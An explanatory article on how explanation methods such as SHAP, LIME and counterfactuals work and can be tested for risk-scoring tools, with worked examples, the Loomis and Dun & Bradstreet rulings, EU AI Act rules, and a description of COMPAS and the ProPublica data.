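# Testing explanation methods on decision tools used in courts, prisons, welfare and finance

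## Explanation methods and how they are tested

Risk-scoring tools are computer programs that estimate the risk of an unwanted outcome for a particular person or transaction, such as rearrest before trial, default on a loan or a fraudulent card payment. Courts, prisons, welfare agencies, lenders and fraud teams use them when deciding whom to release, investigate, lend to or turn away. A person who loses a loan or a release date partly because of a high risk score will often ask why the score was high, and the official who has to act on the score may ask the same thing. An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why a model gave a certain output.

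*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three reasons a person affected by a decision may want an explanation: to understand the decision, to find grounds to contest it, and to get an idea of what to change for a better result next time. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another, so it helps to know how the common methods produce explanations before asking how well they work.

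### From inputs to a recommendation

A tool starts from inputs, which many papers call features, such as age, number of earlier arrests, income, or the country a payment comes from. A model, meaning a formula that developers wrote by hand or derived from past cases, turns the inputs into a risk score. Staff rarely act on the score itself. Cut-offs divide the scores into bands, and each band carries a recommendation. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes a fraud model in live use at a large online merchant. The model scores every transaction from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves transactions that score below 500 and declines those above 617, and human analysts review the rest. A payment scoring 616 therefore goes to an analyst, as one scoring 510 does, while one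 scoring 618 is declined.

Because of the cut-offs, explaining the score does not necessarily explain the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) base their argument in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* on this distinction. They also point out that the decision can depend on factors other than the score. For example, a lender may accept a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high enough.

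The merchant's model is a deployed tool, meaning the software in the exact version and setting that staff use for real decisions. Researchers often cannot get access to a deployed tool because the vendor will not release it or the agency will not share the data. They then train their own model, called a stand-in model, on similar data. Findings about a stand-in may also hold for the deployed tool, but that needs separate evidence because two models can give nearly the same scores and still rely on different inputs.

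Some tools hardly need an explanation method. A scorecard that adds two points for a missed court date and one point for a pending charge fits on a page, and anyone can redo the sum by hand. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can take in even a weighted sum once hundreds of inputs contribute to it. For models that are too large or complex to read, researchers add an explanation afterwards, usually by changing the model's inputs and recording how the score changes. This explanation is a second, simpler account of the model, so unlike a printed scorecard, it can misdescribe the model.

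### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

A tool small enough to check by hand shows what the methods do. Suppose it has two yes-or-no inputs, A (an earlier missed court date) and B (no fixed address), and gives the risk in percent as

$$\text{risk} = 10 + 20A + 10B + 30AB$$

where A and B are 1 if present and 0 if absent. A person with neither scores 10. With A alone the score is 30, with B alone 20. The person who asks "why?" has both and scores 70, because the last term adds 30 points only when A and B occur together. Statisticians call such a term an interaction. Most of the trouble with explanations starts there, since those 30 points belong to neither input on its own.

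SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee introduced, is a feature attribution: it gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a score. It takes over a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the inputs are the players and the score is the winnings. The calculation starts from a base value, the score one would expect without knowing anything about the person. It then fills in the person's real inputs one at a time and notes how far the score moves at each step. Since the size of each step depends on what came before, the calculation runs through every possible order and averages:

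$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out input *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the inputs in *S* take this person's values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

This example explains the score of a person with both A and B, starting from a person with neither. Adding A first raises the score from 10 to 30, and adding B then raises it to 70, so A contributes 20 points and B contributes 40. If B is added first, the score goes from 10 to 20 to 70, so B contributes 10 points and A contributes 50. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 35 points to A and 25 to B, adding up to the 60-point difference between 10 and 70. This splits the 30-point interaction equally between the two inputs.

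Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score meets three conditions. The shares and the base value must add up to the score, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input's effect stays the same or grows. This uniqueness is the main argument for SHAP, but the argument is limited because the theorem does not settle what score to assign when some inputs are missing. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the method must fill them in. Lundberg and Lee define the score with missing inputs as an average over cases that share the known values. To simplify the computation, they suggest assuming that inputs are independent, but this can distort the shares when inputs are correlated. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) compared several methods based on the Shapley value that fill in missing inputs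 differently. They found that the methods gave markedly different shares for the same case, even in exact calculations.

Merrick and Taly propose making the comparison explicit and choosing the reference deliberately. In the small example, suppose the reference is someone who already has A but not B, and so scores 30. Both people have A, so it gets 0, and B gets the full 40. A previously had the larger share and now has none, although neither the tool nor the person has changed. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why the score is 70 rather than 10, and the second explains why it is 70 rather than 30.

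The same thing happens with real loan data. Merrick and Taly trained a five-input stand-in model on records from Lending Club, an online lender. They picked a high-income applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.28, whom the model would reject under an assumed cut-off. Comparing this applicant with all applicants gave credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio a share of 0.00 each. Comparing the applicant only with those the model would accept gave them 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Recently opened accounts had the largest share either way, but an applicant who saw only the first list would conclude that income and debt had played no part. I think that difference matters to someone deciding what to dispute, even though the numbers are small.

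Averaging over many references can also hide an input's influence. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 rentals from a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had an average share of only 3 because its positive and negative values cancelled out, yet it had the largest share, ignoring sign, in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons.

### LIME: a straight line near one case

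LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple linear model to the tool's outputs near one case. It makes many altered copies of the case by switching some of its features off, runs the tool on every copy and records the scores. Each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. LIME then looks for the simple formula *g* that best reproduces the scores of the tool *f*:

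$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

*L* is the squared error over the copies, weighted by π so that the nearest copies count most. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on how many inputs the formula may use. The coefficients of the chosen formula are the explanation.

In the small example there are only four versions of the person, with scores of 70, 30, 20 and 10. If each enters the calculation once and each missing factor halves a version's weight, the best-fitting line gives A a coefficient of 40 and B one of 30. Without any discount for distance, the coefficients would be 35 and 25, the same as SHAP's shares. With a very steep discount they approach 50 and 40, which is how much the score falls when only A or only B is removed. Whoever runs LIME has to set the discount, because nothing about the person or the tool determines the right one.

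Lundberg and Lee showed that one weighting turns LIME's regression into a calculation of Shapley values. Under other weightings, the pieces may not add up to the score. In the halving version above, for example, the line predicts 66.7 for a person whose score is 70. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no straight line that represents it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the line fits and showing that figure to the user.

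### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who does not get a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They find such statements by solving a search problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

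Here *x* is the person's actual data, *x′* is the altered version, and *y′* is the score the person would need. The first term penalises the gap between the score for *x′* and *y′*, and the second penalises the distance between *x′* and *x*. The program solves for *x′*, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to *y′*.

The counterfactual that a search finds depends on how the size of a change is measured. As a stand-in model, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network with 941 adjustable weights to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. When they measured change by plain squared distance, the smallest change that produced an average prediction raised the grade-point average to 8.4, which no student can have. They then divided each input's change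 by that input's typical spread in the data and added up the results, a measure that favours changing few inputs. With this measure, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9. For both Black students in the sample, the search also changed race to white, which revealed that the network used race. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

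Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a stricter definition that suits yes-or-no inputs. A set of inputs explains a decision if resetting all of them to a reference value changes the decision and resetting only some of them does not. If the cut-off in the small example is 25, a score of 70 means detention. Removing A lowers the score to 20 and changes the decision, while removing B lowers it only to 30, so A is the only counterfactual explanation. Subtracting A's SHAP share of 35 from 70 gives 35, which is above the cut-off and would wrongly suggest that removing A does not change the decision.

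The answer also depends on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 35, removing either input is enough to change the decision, but at 15 both would have to be removed. SHAP's shares stay at 35 and 25 in both cases because they describe the score, which doesn't depend on the cut-off.

SHAP may not show which inputs must change to alter a decision, even when it is applied to the decision instead of the score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues tested this on two toy systems. In one, the decision changed only if two inputs changed together; in the other, a change to either was enough. SHAP gave both inputs a weight of 0.5 in both systems. Similarly, a loan applicant who learns that income and loan size mattered most can't tell whether to fix one or both.

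Counterfactuals also have limits. Many can exist for one decision, and the nearest may involve something the person cannot change, such as age. They reveal little about how much each input raised the score. They also describe how the tool responds to changed inputs, not how those inputs change in real life. The search treats inputs as if they could change one at a time, whereas a new job may change income, address and debts together. A defendant who wants to know what tipped the decision has reason to ask for a counterfactual, but an auditor measuring how heavily a tool relies on address across thousands of cases will learn more from attributions, provided that the reference is recorded.

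### Faithfulness, consistency and usefulness

Tests of explanation methods measure qualities such as faithfulness, consistency and usefulness. Faithfulness, called fidelity in some papers, is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Consistency is whether different methods, or repeated runs of one method, give the same explanation for the same case. Usefulness is whether an explanation helps people make better decisions, or contest wrong ones more effectively, than they would with the score alone. A faithful explanation can still be too long to use, and a consistent method can repeat the same error on every run.

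Checking faithfulness directly requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built models as sums of separate terms so that they knew what each term contributed. They generated 2,000 artificial formulas and compared the true contributions with those given by SHAP, LIME and three other methods. Every method's errors grew as the formulas gained inputs and interactions, though SHAP did best overall.

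Carmichael and Scheirer also trained stand-in models on data about US defendants from COMPAS, a court risk tool, and on credit data from the scoring company FICO. On an error scale where 0 means a perfect match in proportions, SHAP scored 0.003 or less on all four models, while LIME ranged from 0.062 to 0.949. These results favour SHAP, but the test cannot check how a method divides an interaction between two inputs, because the model itself contains no such division. The test adds up the method's shares for both inputs and compares only the total with the truth. In the small example, the test would pass a split of 25 and 35 as readily as one of 35 and 25.

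The methods give less consistent results because they rely on samples. Thirty inputs form more than a billion subsets, so SHAP software usually estimates the average for large models, and LIME works from a random set of copies. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Merrick and Taly measured the uncertainty in Shapley values. With 100 reference cases, the hour of the day in their bicycle model received a share of −10, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the direction of the effect was unknown. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1.

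Disagreement between two methods is harder to interpret than disagreement between two runs of the same method. For the same tool and the same person, SHAP gave 35 and 25 while LIME gave 40 and 30, and neither result contains an arithmetic error. Before treating this difference as a failure, a tester has to check that both methods measure the same thing.

### Three levels of test and four requirements

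Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests into three levels. The least demanding level needs no volunteers and uses computation alone to score explanations on a formal measure, as Carmichael and Scheirer did. The measure is only a proxy for what people need, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend such tests mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated.

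At the next level, lay people do simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the inputs and an explanation, or say what would have to change to alter the output. The last task would reveal the subtraction error described above. Such experiments can recruit many participants at modest cost, but they cannot show what a judge with a full docket would do.

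The most demanding level of testing has professionals do the real task, or a close version of it, and measures the result the work is meant to produce, such as more errors caught or less discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline of how much another person's explanation would have helped.

Amarasinghe and colleagues set four requirements for a test of this last kind:

- the real task, with measures of success that reflect what the organisation is trying to achieve
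- real data from the setting where the tool runs
- real users, with the expertise of the people who do the job
- sound inference, which means enough cases, the right comparison groups and an analysis that takes uncertainty into account

They argue that existing studies each miss at least one. Their example for the fourth is a trial in which five anaesthetists tried to spot patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The doctors did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with the patient data alone. No group saw the predictions without the explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions. Adding that group would still not show whether the content of the explanations mattered, which is why some experiments add placebo explanations with random or irrelevant content.

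The third requirement, as Amarasinghe and colleagues word it, covers the professionals who perform the task. Defendants and loan applicants also use explanations, but for a different purpose. An experiment testing whether explanations help them contest wrong scores would need people in their position, some scores known to be wrong, and a realistic way to challenge those scores.

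## What courts, laws and scholars ask an explanation to do

Judges and legislators usually write about accurate information, meaningful information and reasons, rather than feature attributions or counterfactuals. They seldom specify how to check whether an explanation is good enough, so testing a method against a legal demand starts with rewriting the demand as a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "a defendant who reads the explanation can find a wrong input".

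### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included three scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and all three were high. The judge cited them among other reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

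Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because he could not check whether his COMPAS scores were accurate. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) records that the developer, Northpointe, treated COMPAS as a trade secret and did not disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores. Loomis could see his scores, as bars on a chart, and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. He could check the answer that gave 12 earlier arrests, but he could not find out how much that number had raised his score or whether a mistake in it would have mattered.

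The court found no violation of due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. It reasoned that Loomis could verify the answers and argue from other facts that the scores were wrong, and that the sentencing judge had seen the same copy of the report. The judge therefore did not rely on information hidden from Loomis, but nobody in the courtroom knew how the tool had arrived at its result. The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each person with a reference group of the same gender. Rerunning the tool with the gender changed would probably not have settled this, since the score could change under either account.

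The ruling limits how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and may not treat them as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores has to carry these limits in writing, together with warnings that:

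- the vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores come from group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin
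- the developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing

These warnings are the same for every defendant, so they do not explain anyone's score. The court expected them to help judges decide how much weight a score deserves. An experiment could test this by giving judges the same case file with and without the warnings.

The sentencing judge said that the sentence would have been exactly the same if the report had never mentioned COMPAS. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) objects that whether the scores contributed to the sentence depends instead on what the judge would have done if they had been different. A judge who regards high scores as mere confirmation might still have hesitated over three low ones. So explaining how a tool reached its score does not tell a defendant how the score affected the decision, which is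 part of what the defendant wants to know.

Wisconsin's corrections department expects staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the tool does not take into account. An explanation that lists what the tool did consider might help staff identify those cases, and researchers could measure whether it does.

### "Meaningful information" in European law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people an additional right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase means.

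The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

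An expert for the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this, the expert also asked for a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The complexity of a system also does not excuse a company from explaining it.

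The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. If the real calculation differed from the equal weighting the company had described, the company had to explain the difference. The explanation must also let the person understand which of their data the system used. The Court added that, for a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. That comes close to the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues, although the Court did not prescribe any method. It derived the right to an explanation from its purpose, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

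Loomis did get a chance to check his recorded answers. A separate part of the GDPR covers this kind of check, giving people a right of access to their own data so that they can make sure the data are correct. An explanation that doesn't reveal a wrong input may therefore still be lawful, as long as the person can see the inputs by other means. A tester should give participants both the explanation and the record of inputs, because a person who contests a decision would have both.

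The Court also treated trade secrets differently from the Wisconsin judges. A company that considers the information secret must hand it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court found an Austrian provision incompatible with this requirement because it generally denied access where a trade secret was at stake. CK may never see the formula, but an authority or court independent of the company can compare it with the explanation.

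Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes two earlier disagreements about the right. The first was whether it covers scores that a human lender only consults. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The second was whether a person may learn the reasons for their own result or only the general weights of the factors. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only general weights, whereas the Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, wanted both. General weights can mislead, since income may carry half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular case. Disclosing only these weights also seems hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment, which refers to explaining the result as well as the mechanism.

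### Article 86, and the rules for police and courts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains another right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The system must have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education, migration or access to essential services, but critical infrastructure is excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer, the bank or agency using the system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

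This differs from what the GDPR requires. A deployer could explain a score perfectly and still not say whether the official followed it, overrode it or barely looked at it. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the article does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 already entitles borrowers to an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. US lenders must give reasons when they deny credit.

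The date from which people can use Article 86 is uncertain. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by late July and moved the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that the general date stands and that the Omnibus postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system. A claimant could argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because it is a right of affected people and is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems. But a deployer could reply that the right concerns high-risk systems, whose rules start in December 2027. The later date is safer to rely on. Even after that date, some tools may stay exempt because, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has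 been published* notes, the Act has a grace period for certain existing systems, and the Omnibus clarifies its scope.

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, not the GDPR, applies when police, prosecutors, criminal courts or prisons process personal data to investigate crimes or carry out sentences. It forbids fully automated decisions with serious adverse effects unless a law authorises them and guarantees at least human intervention. Its preamble mentions an explanation of the decision, but its article on access to data omits the "logic involved" that CK could ask about. A prisoner whose risk score is one item in an official's file therefore gets little from either law. Article 86 could fill part of this gap, because Annex III also lists tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, but EU or national law may restrict the right.

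### Explanation or justification

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, argues that existing methods can mostly deliver what these rules require. It starts from what US law requires of human decision-makers. People want to know what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases ended differently. They don't expect a judge to describe the signals in their neurons. Rerunning software with different inputs can answer the same questions about its decisions without anyone publishing the code.

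They also proposed a way to measure whether the answers are right. An explanation should work as a rule that predicts the tool's output for this case and for cases close to it. If *f* is the tool, *e* the rule and *x*₁ to *xₙ* are slightly altered copies of the case, the test amounts to computing

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of copies with } e(x_j) = f(x_j)}{n}$$

The small tool from the previous section gives a score of at least 30 to anyone who missed a court date, 20 to someone who only lacks a fixed address and 10 to someone with neither factor. If a score above 25 means detention, the rule "detain anyone who missed a court date" matches the tool's decision for all four combinations of these factors. With a cut-off of 15, the rule matches only three, because the tool also detains someone who only lacks an address. A regulator could require a minimum level of agreement between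 the rule and the tool, or require it only in certain kinds of case.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues admit that this can be burdensome. The developer has to store the data behind each decision and know in advance which concepts people will ask about. If age comes up in a lawsuit but nobody recorded it, no one can tell whether other inputs acted as a substitute for it. The same problem affects the obvious test for discrimination, which is to change a person's race and rerun the tool. A tool without race among its inputs will always pass, even if it can infer race from shopping patterns or health records. To detect this, the developer would have to collect the sensitive information it is not supposed to use.

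Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that the law requires reasons mainly because of their effect on the person giving them. Someone who must defend a decision works more slowly and carefully, and worries about colleagues and appeals. Giving reasons also supports due process, acknowledges the human agency of both sides, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Software is not under this pressure, so they conclude that automatic explanations fail at all of these functions except strengthening authority. An explanation that makes a decision look legitimate without improving it could do more harm than no explanation.

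This argument is strongest where software has replaced the human decision-maker, as in CK's case. A judge who uses a risk score must still give reasons, and the decision can still be appealed. The narrower danger there is that a persuasive explanation leads the judge to examine the score less closely. Experiments can test for this, but they cannot show whether a machine-written explanation respects a defendant's agency, which is a moral question.

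Górski objects that a list of influential inputs is the wrong kind of answer because it describes how someone reached a decision, while courts care about what makes the decision right. A judge who consults an expert witness cannot just cite the expert's opinion as the reason for a ruling. Likewise, a bank that uses a credit score should have to connect the facts of the case with the law and the contract in an argument that the customer can follow. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, illustrate the distinction with a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. One can justify the stop as lawful and safe without describing how the car's sensors and software produced it.

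In practice the two kinds of answer depend on each other. Suppose a lender's software rejects an applicant because of her postcode, and an employee then writes a letter citing her debts. The letter may contain facts, rules and a sound argument, but it gives the wrong reason for the rejection, and only a test of what the software responded to would reveal this. Even a test that correctly identifies the postcode as the cause does not settle whether the lender was allowed to use it. The claim that the human standard is usually attainable therefore holds for which factors mattered, but not for whether they were good reasons.

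### A prototype for tax fraud

In *Exploring explainable AI in the tax domain*, Górski, Kuźniacki and colleagues (2024) assessed explanation methods against a duty that binds tax authorities in most countries to state the facts and the law behind a decision. The reasons have to be clear and reflect the authority's real motives. The team had no deployed tool, so they built a prototype fraud detector using data on 6,465 cases from the Buenos Aires tax authority. Each case had nine yes-or-no features, such as whether labour costs and sales were mismatched. Two features never varied, and many cases with identical features differed in whether the taxpayer had committed fraud. To protect privacy, the team trained its models on 1,300 artificial cases that resembled the real ones.

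The neural network the team chose to explain classified 66 percent of the test cases correctly. Of the 195 cases in the published results, 150 were not fraudulent, so a program that labelled every case "no fraud" would have been right 77 percent of the time. The team did not aim for high accuracy, but a weak model affects the explanations too. According to one counterfactual, the network would have classified a flagged taxpayer as "no fraud" if the information on excess deductions had been missing. This may describe the network correctly, but it is useless as a reason for accusing someone of fraud, and it suggests that the taxpayer would have been better off keeping worse records.

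Two authors with legal training rated how easy each method was to understand and how well it would help a taxpayer contest the result. They had found the raw outputs so hard to follow that their technical colleagues added plain-language descriptions. LIME did best among the methods applied to the network, but the team still placed it below the legal minimum for direct use in tax decisions. The raters found SHAP's chart of the factors that raised or lowered a score unintuitive.

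The raters gave their highest marks to a list of if-then rules, a model that needs no separate explanation. It was also by far the least accurate, at 31 percent, and wrongly flagged 132 of the 150 honest taxpayers. Its first rule assigns a 22.4 percent probability of fraud to someone with a labour-cost discrepancy and underreported working hours, while someone who matches none of the rules gets 98.1 percent. The raters were asked about readability, and anyone can read these rules, but no authority could defend them as reasons. The team deliberately left faithfulness out of the evaluation, and no taxpayers took part. The ratings are therefore better evidence of what lawyers find readable than of whether any method would satisfy the duty to give reasons in a real tax case.

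### Explaining what the tool does to its setting

All of these demands take the prediction itself as given, but Khosrowi and van Basshuysen question it because a risk score can help bring about what it predicts. They imagine an 18-year-old with no criminal record who gets five years in prison because of a high score. Another prisoner extorts money from him, he joins a gang for protection, and after his release he kills a man for the gang. The prediction was correct, but he might never have harmed anyone if he had been given probation.

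The usual check on a tool compares its predictions with what people later did, and this case would count as a success. The effect can also make an irrelevant trait look predictive. Suppose that judges used to imprison people with blue hair more often, and that prison increases reoffending. Blue hair will then go along with reoffending in the records, and a developer may include it in a tool. Written with *B* for blue hair, *I* for imprisonment and *R* for reoffending, the situation is

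$$P(R \mid B) > P(R) \quad\text{but}\quad P(R \mid B, I) = P(R \mid I)$$

Hair colour adds no information once we know whether a person went to prison. SHAP could faithfully report that blue hair raised the score by 10 points, but the defendant would still not learn that the connection is entirely due to past prison sentences.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen therefore ask for "explainability-in-context", an account of how a tool interacts with the institutions around it. In practice, the tool would predict risk separately for each possible sentence. If a person's risk is 30 percent after probation and 45 percent after prison, a single score of 45 percent does not show that 15 of those points come from choosing prison over probation. With both figures, a judge could see the difference and a defence lawyer could use it in argument. As of 2023, they knew of no risk tool that offered this.

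Such predictions are hard to produce because nobody observes the same person after prison and after probation. Judges also tend to imprison people they already consider dangerous, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the harm prison does. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call their diagrams a simplification and point to more advanced methods of causal analysis. They do not want courts to stop using risk tools in the meantime. A judge's private hunch that someone is dangerous can fulfil itself in the same way, and is harder to examine.

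### The demands as testable statements

The table restates the demands so that a study could find them true or false for a particular tool and explanation.

| Statement | Where the demand comes from | How one could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The person can find a wrong input from the explanation and the data that come with it. | Supreme Court of Wisconsin; Court of Justice of the European Union, under the right of access to data | Plant errors in some files and count how many people find them |
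| The person can tell which of their data the tool used. | Court of Justice of the European Union | Ask readers to separate used inputs from unused ones |
| The explanation matches what the tool did in this case. | Court of Justice of the European Union; Doshi-Velez and colleagues | Measure agreement on altered copies of the case |
| Making the change that the explanation names would change the result. | Doshi-Velez and colleagues; accepted as one possible form by the Court of Justice of the European Union | Rerun the deployed tool with the changed input |
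| People contest wrong decisions more successfully with the explanation than with the score alone. | Court of Justice of the European Union, from the purpose of the right | Assign explanations at random to people with right and wrong scores |
| The person can tell what part the score played in the official's decision. | Article 86 of the AI Act | Compare readers' answers with how officials decide the same case under different scores |
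| Written warnings lead judges to give a score the weight it deserves. | Supreme Court of Wisconsin | Give judges strong and weak scores, with and without warnings |
| The stated reasons support the decision in law and are the real ones. | Górski and colleagues; Górski on legal support | Have lawyers assess the reasons, then check them against the tool's behaviour |
| The explanation shows how the predicted risk depends on the decision. | Khosrowi and van Basshuysen | Check separate predictions for each sentence against causal estimates |

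Anyone who can run the deployed tool can compute agreement and the effect of a named change. Testing the other statements requires human participants. The test of contesting must include correct scores as well as wrong ones, because otherwise an explanation that merely encouraged everyone to complain would look like a success.

The legal texts do not set pass marks, such as the share of readers who must find a planted error or how often an explanation may disagree with the tool. A tester who wants to report a pass or a failure has to choose a threshold and defend it before seeing the results. The choice is harder because an explanation short enough for a lay reader may leave out the input that was wrong.

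## COMPAS: testing explanations without access to the tool

Eric Loomis never learned how much his 12 recorded arrests had raised his COMPAS scores, and outside researchers cannot find out either. Northpointe, which trades as equivant, developed and sells COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) lists Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Wyoming and New Mexico among the places that use it. In 2026, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* analysed four years of its predictions at a jail in New Mexico.

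### What the vendor has published

Staff complete a questionnaire of 137 items, partly from records and partly from the person's own answers. The items cover past arrests, whether the person's mother was ever arrested, and how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage. COMPAS calculates one raw score for the risk of any new offence and another for the risk of a violent one. The software converts each raw score to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population, so the same raw score can become a 6 in one county and a 7 in another.

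Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the raw violence score:

$$\text{score} = -w_1\,\text{age} - w_2\,\text{age at first arrest} + w_3\,\text{violence} + w_4\,\text{work and education} + w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

The last three terms are subscales, which are subtotals that combine the answers to several items. The guide lists the items in each subscale but doesn't give the weights *w* or explain how the answers are combined.

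equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects to descriptions of COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, because most of the items assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. The item counts in Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, support this. They come to 26 items for each of the two scores, besides the two ages. Race is not among them, according to equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias*, although answers about work and education may differ between racial groups.

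### The Broward County data

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that 61 percent of those the tool rated likely to reoffend did so. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. ProPublica then published the data.

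Researchers rarely get real risk scores together with each person's race and later record, so they used these data heavily. *Algorithms and Recidivism* (Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews 126 papers and finds a clear increase in their number after 2016, which it links to ProPublica's article and the Loomis ruling. *ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) now supplies the data ready for use, along with software for SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations.

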